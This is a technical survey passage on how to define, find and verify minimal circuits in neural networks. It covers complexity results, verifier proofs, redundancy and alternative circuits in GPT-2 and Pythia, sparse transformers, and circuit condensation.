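Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four definitions. All of them assume a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, which the researcher chooses. A circuit that passes this test is

- **quasi-minimal** if it contains at least one unit whose removal makes it fail
- **locally minimal** if removing any single unit makes it fail
- **subset-minimal** if no smaller circuit inside it passes
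- **cardinally minimal** if no circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer units.

Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six units:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The network combines all six units with it. Equal units cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is always $x_2$. A removed unit counts as 0, and a circuit passes only if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

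| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1, v_6$ | Yes | No | No | No |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $v_1$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the three-unit circuit, removing $v_1$ leaves two units that cancel, and removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Every single removal therefore breaks the circuit. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which passes. The −1 and +1 units in Niels and Iván's model have the same effect. (Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is weaker than local minimality, because it allows a researcher to remove other heads before testing each one.)

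A circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal only if removing units can sometimes improve the score. Hadad and colleagues call a test *monotonic* if adding units never turns a pass into a fail. Under a monotonic test, suppose that a smaller circuit $S$ inside $C$ passes, and let $v$ be a unit of $C$ that is not in $S$. Then $C$ without $v$ also passes, because it contains all of $S$, so $C$ is not locally minimal. The test in the example is not monotonic, because $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails but $\{v_1\}$ passes. Most tests on real networks are not monotonic either, because networks contain units that work against the behaviour, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

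Even when the test is monotonic, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. In the hypothetical network of 100 units, suppose the feature is the larger of $u_1$ and $u_2 \times u_3$. The circuit $\{u_2, u_3\}$ is subset-minimal, since either unit alone gives 0, but $u_1$ alone also passes the test.

A search that removes one unit at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can remove only $v_6$ from the six-unit network, whatever order it follows. It stops with five units, although one would be enough. Repeating the search wouldn't help, because the five-unit circuit is locally minimal.

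### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A compression ratio is meant to describe the smallest circuit in the network, so the circuit it measures must be cardinally minimal. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how quickly any algorithm could find such a circuit. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, and treated each neuron as a unit. Some of their questions concern the network's output on a given input, and others concern its output on every possible input.

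| Question | Given input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | Intractable | Intractable, and harder |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Do some $k$ neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | Intractable | Intractable |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | Intractable | Intractable |
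| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Tractable | Open |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |

A question is "intractable" if no algorithm can answer it for every network in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, assuming a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow, its weights are small and the requested circuit has few neurons.

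Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as the researcher wants by running longer. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may fail occasionally. These results don't rule out a method that always finds a circuit within some fixed factor of the minimum, such as twice its size, but nobody has one.

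Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly. The researcher puts the units in any order and considers the circuits made of the first unit, the first two, and so on. The empty circuit fails and the full network passes, so at some point adding one unit turns a fail into a pass. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds such a point, in about 15 tests for GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. The resulting circuit may still be large. The complete six-unit network, for example, is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ breaks it.

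ACDC runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the intractable problems. They suggest it sometimes gives interesting results anyway because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many units whose removal does no harm. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that published GPT-2 circuits contain unnecessary edges.

The hardness results concern the worst case, so trained networks could still have regular structure that makes their smallest circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They are more hopeful about questions about a given input, because researchers can translate several of these into logic problems that good general-purpose solvers can handle.

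A successful search therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Hamblin and colleagues found a circuit of 13 kernels, which proves that 13 are enough. To show that 12 are too few, they would have to rule out about $4 \times 10^{40}$ sets of 12, unless someone finds a shortcut.

### Proving faithfulness instead of sampling it

Another problem with the usual keep-only test is that it checks a circuit on a finite set of inputs, so a slightly different input might break the circuit. Hadad and colleagues solve this problem for small networks with a *verifier*, a program that can prove a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region.

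A verifier normally examines one network. To compare two, Hadad and colleagues join the full network $G$ to a copy of the circuit $C$, feed both the same input and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. A circuit passes if

$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a test input}$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to the input that the proof covers. They then removed units one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier could prove that the smaller circuit still passed. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test on sampled inputs. Both versions put zeros in place of the removed units.

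| Images | Circuit size, sampled test | Circuits that hold across the region | Circuit size, proof | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

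Sizes are averages, counted in neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the rest. Every circuit found by proof holds across its region by construction. These circuits are on average at most about three neurons or filters larger than the sampled ones, most of which failed somewhere close to the inputs on which they had passed.

The proofs took thousands of times as long as sampling, even though the networks were small image classifiers of the kind used to benchmark verifiers. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

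They also used the verifier to test the choice of replacement value. In this test, the removed units can take any set of values that they produce together on some input in a region, and the circuit has to match the network for all of them. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by replacing units with zeros passed, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with means. The circuits that the verifier found were about the same size, though for the digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros. This is possible because zero may not be among the values a unit can take, and because this kind of search doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit.

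Requiring both kinds of proof can make the test monotonic, and a single pass of removals then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. This is because a unit added to the circuit takes its true value, which the test already covered when the unit was outside. But this works only if the removed units can take any combination of their individual values, and in most networks they can't, because units that respond to the same input are correlated.

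In the six-unit example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are always equal. Suppose the test instead let every unit vary independently. Then $v_1$ alone would fail, because the units outside it would no longer cancel. Only circuits containing all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ would pass. The test would be monotonic and the search would find the true minimum, but that minimum would be five units instead of one.

### A lower limit from removal tests

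Hadad and colleagues also found a way to prove that no smaller circuit exists. They call a set of units a *blocking set* if every circuit that contains none of those units fails. Under a monotonic test, a researcher can check this with an ordinary removal test, removing the set from the full network. Every circuit that passes contains at least one unit from each blocking set, so the smallest set of units that does this is the smallest circuit.

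For example, the only blocking set that matters for the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is the pair, and choosing one unit from it gives a circuit of size 1. For the product, each unit is a blocking set by itself, so the circuit must include both.

Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on the size of the circuit. Hadad and colleagues tested removing every set of up to three units. In some runs, the circuit found by removing units one at a time was the same size as the lower limit, which proves that it was the smallest possible under that test. In other runs, it was larger than the limit. The method is slow because the number of sets to test rises steeply with their size. A network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

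### Circuits in simulated nervous systems

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, looked for small circuits in simulations of the fruit fly's nervous system. These simulations take their connections from a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, and model the neurons' activity with simple equations. The researchers always kept the neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons whose activity they measured, because without them there would be no task to test.

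For one simulation, of walking, earlier researchers had already published a circuit. The simulation contains 4,604 neurons, of which 145 are protected, and the circuit adds three others to those 145. Mahdavi and colleagues tested the circuit on 32 random settings of the model's parameters. It passed on all 32, with an average loss of 0.017 in a score for rhythmic motor activity. Removing any one of the three neurons made it fail on all 32, with an average loss of 0.912, the same as removing all three. The circuit also failed when one of the three was replaced with the neuron of the same type on the other side of the body.

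They call such circuits certified, but the guarantee is statistical and much weaker than Hadad and colleagues' proofs. No failures in 32 trials means, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 9.1%. The loss on the worst setting was 0.332, about 20 times the average.

The search tries to remove large blocks of neurons, and splits a block into parts when removing all of it fails. Of seven runs from random starting points, five reached the published size of 148 neurons, and three of those five found the published set itself. The other two runs stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons. A researcher who had made only the 4,046-neuron run would have concluded that walking in this model needs nearly the whole network.

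In another experiment with a stricter tolerance, the search returned 155 neurons for the same task, even though the published 148 also meet that tolerance. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore describe all their sizes as the best found, not proven minima.

Two of the runs that reached 148 neurons replaced one of the three published neurons with neuron 86. The version with neuron 86 loses 0.078 on average, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.05 and passes at 0.10. Whether the known minimum is unique therefore depends on the tolerance.

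### A ceiling on disruption

The protected neurons, which the search is not allowed to remove, can produce much of the behaviour by themselves, so removing other neurons can disrupt it only to a limited extent. Mahdavi and colleagues measured this by removing every unprotected neuron.

| Simulation | Neurons | Protected | Loss when all the others are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4,604 | 145 | 0.912 |
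| Part of the nerve cord, all connections excitatory | 2,488 | 72 | about 0.63 |
| The same part, with inhibition | 2,488 | 72 | 0.051 |
| Whole central nervous system | 176,422 | 18,752 | 0.746 |

In the excitatory nerve-cord model, the 72 protected neurons alone keep a score of 0.369, so no removal can lower the score by more than about 0.63. The best circuit at a tolerance of 0.5 had 276 neurons removed and scored 0.49 lower, which is 78% of the maximum possible loss. Removing 276 neurons at random lowered the score by about the same amount, 0.502, so the search had not found a special set. Dividing both losses by the loss from full ablation, as the disruption formula does, would have made them easier to interpret.

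When Mahdavi and colleagues added inhibition to the same model, the protected neurons kept 94.9% of the response. At any tolerance above about 5%, the smallest circuit therefore contains no searchable neurons, so the compression ratio has no meaning.

For the whole nervous system, keeping 93 of 157,670 searchable neurons met a tolerance of 0.5, while keeping 788 at random never did. Those 93 neurons still leave a loss of 0.462 out of a possible 0.746. Their faithfulness is only about 0.38, on a scale where the protected neurons alone score 0 and the full network scores 1.

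### Many circuits for one task

Neuron 86 raises the question of how many circuits of about the same size can do the same job. The most systematic evidence from toy models, as Makou and colleagues describe it, comes from Méloux and colleagues, who trained small networks on logical functions, listed every candidate explanation and found many circuits that made no errors. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and larger networks had far more explanations. In statistical terms, the correct explanation is not *identifiable*, because several fit the evidence equally well. In separate work, Méloux and colleagues found that the gradient-based scores used by methods such as EAP vary widely from input to input, which is another reason two searches can disagree.

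Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small on purpose. They learned a mask over the model's edges, with zeros in place of whatever the mask removed. After finding one circuit $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. The penalty pushes the second search away from edges that the first had used.

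For the Mary-and-John sentences, this gave one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Each ranked the right name higher in every test sentence, and removing either from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Across eight other tasks and task variants, pairs of circuits shared 5.1% to 11.0%.

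The overlap of 96 edges is about twice what chance predicts, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges. More runs give much stronger evidence for a common part. With the penalty in place, 20 searches produced circuits averaging 929 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all 20. Random circuits of that size would almost never have even one edge common to all 20. Those 11 edges alone were enough to get the right name more than 90% of the time.

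The amount of overlap also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches with other methods on the same task.

| Search | What the search tries to preserve | Average edges | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask with overlap penalty | The choice of name | 929 | 11 |
| Learned mask, different random starts | The choice of name | 987 | 20 |
| Edge Pruning | The choice of name | 320 | 35 |
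| Edge Pruning | The model's probabilities for every word | 499 | 226 |
| ACDC, values from another sentence | The model's probabilities for every word | 353 | 174 |
| ACDC, zeros | The model's probabilities for every word | 2,195 | 302 |

When Edge Pruning had to match all of the model's probabilities, nearly half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run, compared with about a tenth when it only had to choose the right name. The second requirement is easier to meet because many sets of edges can rank one name above another. The comparison is rough, since the number of edges common to all runs can only fall as runs are added.

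Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the same point. If each edge adds a small amount to the score, there are so many possible sets of edges that many very different ones add up to nearly the same total. As long as that total is far enough above the point where the model would change its answer, all of these sets give the right word. With the mean of 100 units, for example, if any value above 0.3 counts as correct, any 31 units are enough, so three circuits can pass with no units in common. None of the three is special, because the feature is spread over all 100 units.

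### Three edges

Chen and colleagues also tested every subset of the 11 shared edges and found that three were enough for 86.7% accuracy, at a compression ratio of about 10,800. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, and then to the output.

This circuit is surprising because Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The explanation may be that the circuit includes no input that determines where the head attends. With those inputs set to zero, the head would attend to every word equally and lower the score of each. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" would fall further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the circuit's answer depends on how often each name appears, unlike the mechanism Wang and colleagues found in the intact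 model.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain from the chain alone, because cutting one link already breaks the chain. It suggests that the same components also affect the answer by other routes. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, they no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the sentences by the order of the two names and searched for each order separately, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

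### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. A language model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They divided words into four bands by how common they are and added a control condition with words sampled by frequency. Running ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six.

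Circuits for rare and common words had somewhat different edges, but circuits for the same frequency band differed nearly as much from run to run. The difference between rare and common words therefore may not mean that the model handles them differently. The table gives the overlap between runs on the same band, as a share of all edges in either circuit, and the performance of the edges that appeared in all five conditions.

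| Pythia model | Overlap between two runs on the same band | Accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions, as a share of the full circuit's |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 53.3% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 13.7% |

Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M, so the last column may not mean that larger models have less of a shared mechanism. One would expect both results if a network has spare routes. If one step of a computation can take either of two equally good routes, and each of five searches finds one at random, the chance that all five find the same route is 1 in 16. The strict core will therefore usually lack that step, but the looser core will always include it because at least three of the five searches must find the same route.

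Other tests suggested a single computation. Edges found for only one band provided 81% to 97% as much benefit on the other bands. In models larger than 70M parameters, copying internal activations from a sentence with words of one band into a sentence with words of another made the model produce the first sentence's answer at least 94% of the time. To check that their method could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found separate circuits for the two rules.

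But the results depend on the ablation method. Makou and colleagues obtained the figures in the table by giving removed edges values from a corrupted sentence. When they used zeros instead, the circuits in the three largest models performed almost at chance, and when they used mean values, the strict core stopped working in those models.

The choice of ablation also affects the evidence against specialised circuits. When the ablation used values from corrupted sentences, edges found for one band had a small but statistically significant advantage on that band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ablation, because the advantage was not significant with mean values. But in the three largest models the advantage was larger with mean values, at about 5 to 7 points, so it may have lacked significance only because the results were noisier.

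How much circuits overlap also depends on whether they are compared by component or by edge. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the components in the strict core, instead of only the edges that ACDC had selected, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points in the largest model. The circuits had used different connections between largely the same components. A researcher who counts attention heads and MLPs might therefore report one stable circuit where a researcher who counts edges would report many.

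### What it means for a feature to depend on a circuit

Chen and colleagues' first two circuits shared few edges, but each passed both a keep-only test and a removal test. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it can destroy that behaviour, even if most of its parts are not necessary.

This can happen, for example, when a feature equals $u_1 \times \max(u_2, u_3)$. Keeping $u_1$ and $u_2$ preserves the feature, and removing both destroys it, so $\{u_1, u_2\}$ has a faithfulness of 1 and a disruption of 1. The same is true of $\{u_1, u_3\}$. The unit they share, $u_1$, is not enough by itself, just as the strict core in the largest Pythia model was not. The feature depends on $u_1$ and on having at least one of $u_2$ and $u_3$. It would be wrong to say that it depends on $\{u_1, u_2\}$, because removing $u_2$ alone changes nothing.

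To test whether each unit in a circuit is indispensable, a researcher could remove the units one at a time as well as together, then search for new circuits with each unit excluded in turn. A unit is indispensable only if no circuit without it passes the test. Adolfi and colleagues' results imply that this is hard to prove in a large network. Repeated searches can show that a unit is replaceable, but a unit that turns up every time may still be replaceable, because the search method may be biased towards it.

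A feature can have more than one minimal circuit but only one minimal size. Both circuits in this example have two units, and no single unit is enough, so the compression ratio is 50 whichever circuit the search returns.

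## Models altered so that their circuits are small, 2025 to 2026

A researcher can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 edges, but not every subset of a circuit with 400. Most researchers have looked for smaller circuits by searching more thoroughly through networks with fixed weights. Since late 2025, some have instead trained networks to have small circuits.

Hamblin and colleagues did something similar in 2022, when they trained a version of AlexNet with a penalty that pushed whole kernels towards zero. In the newer studies, researchers alter language models, either from the start of training or after it has finished.

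### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost every channel of the running total that its layer reads and writes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many channels.

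Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over the model's nodes by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The nodes were neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced each removed node's activation with its average over the general training text. The circuit for a task was the smallest one they found that reached a task loss of 0.15.

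They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Across the range of task losses they tried, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges, which are nonzero weights between the nodes kept. The mask removes nodes rather than edges, so counting edges may explain part of the gap. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a handful in a sparse one. The sparse model's circuits therefore need not have 16 times fewer nodes.

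Some of these circuits are small enough to read in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, after the researchers removed a few leftover nodes by hand. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

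Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on their tasks. Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to predict mistakes, which tests an explanation in a way that ablation cannot. In their explanation, the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

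### Where the faithfulness falls short

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which also tests what each unit is supposed to represent. Causal scrubbing requires that if an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them makes no difference. The team tested a version of this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, which worked for some tasks but not all.

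Causal scrubbing also requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on the training text, not only its mean. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still informative because it pushes the model into unfamiliar states, which should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. Mean ablation could also make a circuit look better than it is by removing variation that the intact model has to handle, and they rely on the removal test to make that less likely.

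They preferred mean activations to activations copied from a paired prompt because copying can leave out part of the mechanism. One task requires the model to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so a copied activation still contains the name, unlike a mean over general code. With copying, the circuit can therefore omit the part of the model that tracks the name.

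After pruning, the researchers also fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's output scores, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Like the constants fitted in optimal ablation, the adjustment makes a small circuit easier to find.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

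### Sufficient circuits that the model can do without

A model can also have dense weights and sparse activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, and at each word the model sets all but the eight most active to zero. They wanted a language model whose neurons have clear enough meanings to serve as a reference for testing interpretability methods.

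They looked for circuits behind single predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They measured faithfulness as the probability of the predicted word with only the circuit's neurons on, divided by its probability in the full model. The residual was the same ratio with only the circuit's neurons off. Both tests turned neurons off by setting them to zero, which suits this model better than most because a typical neuron is already at zero on nearly every input.

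Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within the 50-neuron limit, and the median size was 12 neurons. The results of the removal tests varied much more, as these five examples show.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for a faithfulness of 0.95 | Residual without those neurons | Residual without the 20-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| better | 10 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
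| eat | 11 | 0.198 | 0.142 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.606 | 0.379 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 | 0.625 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", yet the model keeps about 90% of the word's probability without them. With circuits fixed at 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. Ten circuits passed both tests, four passed only the keep-only test, one passed only the removal test, and one failed both. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high probabilities that remain after removal to redundant pathways that support the same word, as in the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$.

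Removing a slightly larger circuit can leave much less of a word's probability. For the word "door", removing 20 neurons left 71% of the probability, but removing 27 left no more than 20%. The extra seven neurons may include the last of several substitutes, so testing removal at only one circuit size could easily give a wrong estimate of how redundant the model is.

Removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged, at 99.8%, but this is a weak control. The prompt has ten words, so if each word is one token, at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active on it. A random set of 11 would include none of them about nine times in ten. Drawing the control from the active neurons would show whether the circuit's neurons matter more than other active neurons.

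The same count affects the compression ratio, which is about 3,400 for 12 neurons out of 40,960 but about 33 for 12 out of 400. Each of these circuits has to explain only one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work on every example of a task. Korznikov and colleagues report no circuits from a dense model for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the small size comes from the sparse activations.

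### Condensing a behaviour in a finished model

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) alters a finished model until a chosen behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. Unlike training a new model from scratch, this helps a researcher who wants to study an existing one. The method freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank adapter, a set of extra weights that adds 1% to 2% to the size of the model.

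Let $z$ record which edges the circuit keeps, so that $\|z\|_0$ is their number, and let $\theta$ be the adapter's weights. The goal is

$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \le 1.05$$

The first condition limits the loss of accuracy on the task to five percentage points. In the second, $\rho$ compares the altered model's perplexity on other text with the original's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so this condition stops the adapter from ruining the model's other abilities. Exact optimisation is impossible at this scale, so the method repeats a loop:

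1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based score that did best on average in the MIB benchmark.
2. Prune the lowest-scoring 30%. Each cut edge carries a value from a corrupted prompt with a different right answer.
3. Heal the damage by training the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the circuit's predicted probabilities match the original model's.
4. Accept the cut if the circuit and the altered model with all its edges both meet the accuracy condition, and the altered model also meets the perplexity condition. Otherwise, restore the last accepted state and try half as large a cut, down to 5% of the edges.

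The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities rather than the right answers. If it were trained on the right answers, the adapter could learn the task anew through the remaining edges, and the circuit would bear little relation to the original computation.

Senthil Kumar tested the method on four behaviours in eight models of up to four billion weights, with three runs of each combination. The circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unaltered models in 30 of the 32 combinations. On average, they were 8.1 times smaller (geometric mean, 95% confidence interval 4.9 to 13.7), but the reduction varied widely between behaviours. The table also gives the results of the removal tests, in which the control was to remove the same number of random edges.

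| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, circuit removed | Accuracy, random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 17.7 times | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sequences (induction) | 18.2 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Argument names in docstrings | 2.7 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On the Mary-and-John sentences, the model chooses between two names, so an accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing. The agreement task is also a choice between two words, but removing its circuit pushed accuracy well below 0.5. The replacement values came from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, so they probably steered the model towards the wrong verb as well as removing information about the right one.

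Running the same loop without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. Healing without pruning left the attribution scores spread over about as many edges as before, so it didn't concentrate the behaviour.

These edge counts cannot be compared with those from earlier searches because Senthil Kumar treats all the heads in a layer as sharing one input, which gives GPT-2 small 2,041 edges instead of about 32,000. The sizes also depend on the replacement values. When the replacements were means instead of values from a corrupted prompt, docstring circuits in two of the models scored zero, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

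### Testing every subset and every pair

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that met the accuracy condition. Seven of the other eight had only one to three more edges than they needed. In the eighth, the loop had kept 12 edges when three were enough. The circuits that EAP-IG found at matching accuracy were all too large for this test, with a median of 416 edges and a minimum of 68.

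The paper calls the 11 circuits "exactly minimal", which in Hadad and colleagues' terms means subset-minimal. The result holds for the adapter as trained and for 200 test examples, so a smaller circuit could exist elsewhere or with a different adapter. Another of Senthil Kumar's experiments did produce some smaller circuits, by training the mask and the adapter together without the loop. This gave a smaller circuit than the loop did in five of the 32 combinations, but no acceptable circuit in 20. For the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, it produced a circuit with five edges, where the loop had stopped at 58.

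The 19 circuits are also unrepresentative. All 12 induction and docstring circuits come from two Gemma models, and these 12 include nine of the 11 minimal circuits. Healing tended to improve these models' perplexity, so the perplexity condition rarely stopped the pruning. No circuit for subject-verb agreement was small enough to test.

For larger circuits, Senthil Kumar removed single edges and counted how many of these removals lowered accuracy by at least five points. In circuits with eight edges or fewer, typically all of them did. Across all sizes, the median share of such edges was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the behaviour. In the EAP-IG circuits, it was zero. A model can therefore depend on a circuit as a whole even if it can lose almost any one of the circuit's edges, as with the mean of 100 units.

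Removing edges in pairs shows whether they depend on each other. Senthil Kumar removed every pair of edges in circuits from 48 runs (169,476 pairs) and compared the damage from each pair with the sum of the damage from removing its two edges separately. Every circuit, including those with only three edges, had at least one pair where these amounts differed noticeably. A typical edge interacted with about seven others.

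In 87% of the strong interactions, removing both edges did *less* damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The same happens with the product of $u_1$ and $u_2$, whereas removing two spare copies would do more damage than the sum. But Senthil Kumar points out that the first removal can also use up most of the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong one's, leaving less for the second to remove. The pair tests therefore show that the edges' effects don't add up, but not that the edges form a chain.

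### Does the small circuit describe the original model?

The objection that led Hamblin and colleagues to rule out retraining also applies to condensation. The small circuits are found in the altered model, and the adapter may have created them. The altered models' perplexity on encyclopedia text is typically 9% higher than the originals', and they score five to seven points lower on a test of predicting a passage's last word. In three of the four model families, they also do worse on harder versions of the Mary-and-John sentences.

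Senthil Kumar offers several kinds of evidence that the circuits still describe the original model, including agreement between their outputs. On new examples, the circuits chose the same answer as the original in a median of 96.5% of cases. For the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit's probabilities were also much closer to the original's than those of an EAP-IG circuit with the same accuracy, with a divergence of 0.056 against 0.50. This agreement is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the healing step trained the adapter to produce it and because two models can give the same answers by different computations.

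A circuit that shares the original model's computation should also share its mistakes. Senthil Kumar used the gap between a circuit's scores for the right and wrong answers to predict which examples the original model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for EAP-IG circuits cut to the same number of edges. The condensed circuits scored higher in 10 of the 11 cases with enough errors to test, all of them on agreement or induction. However, cutting an EAP-IG circuit to that size often leaves it unable to do the task. EAP-IG circuits large enough to do the task predicted errors better than the condensed ones, with a median of 0.981. Healing also rewards a circuit for copying the original model's errors as well as its right answers.

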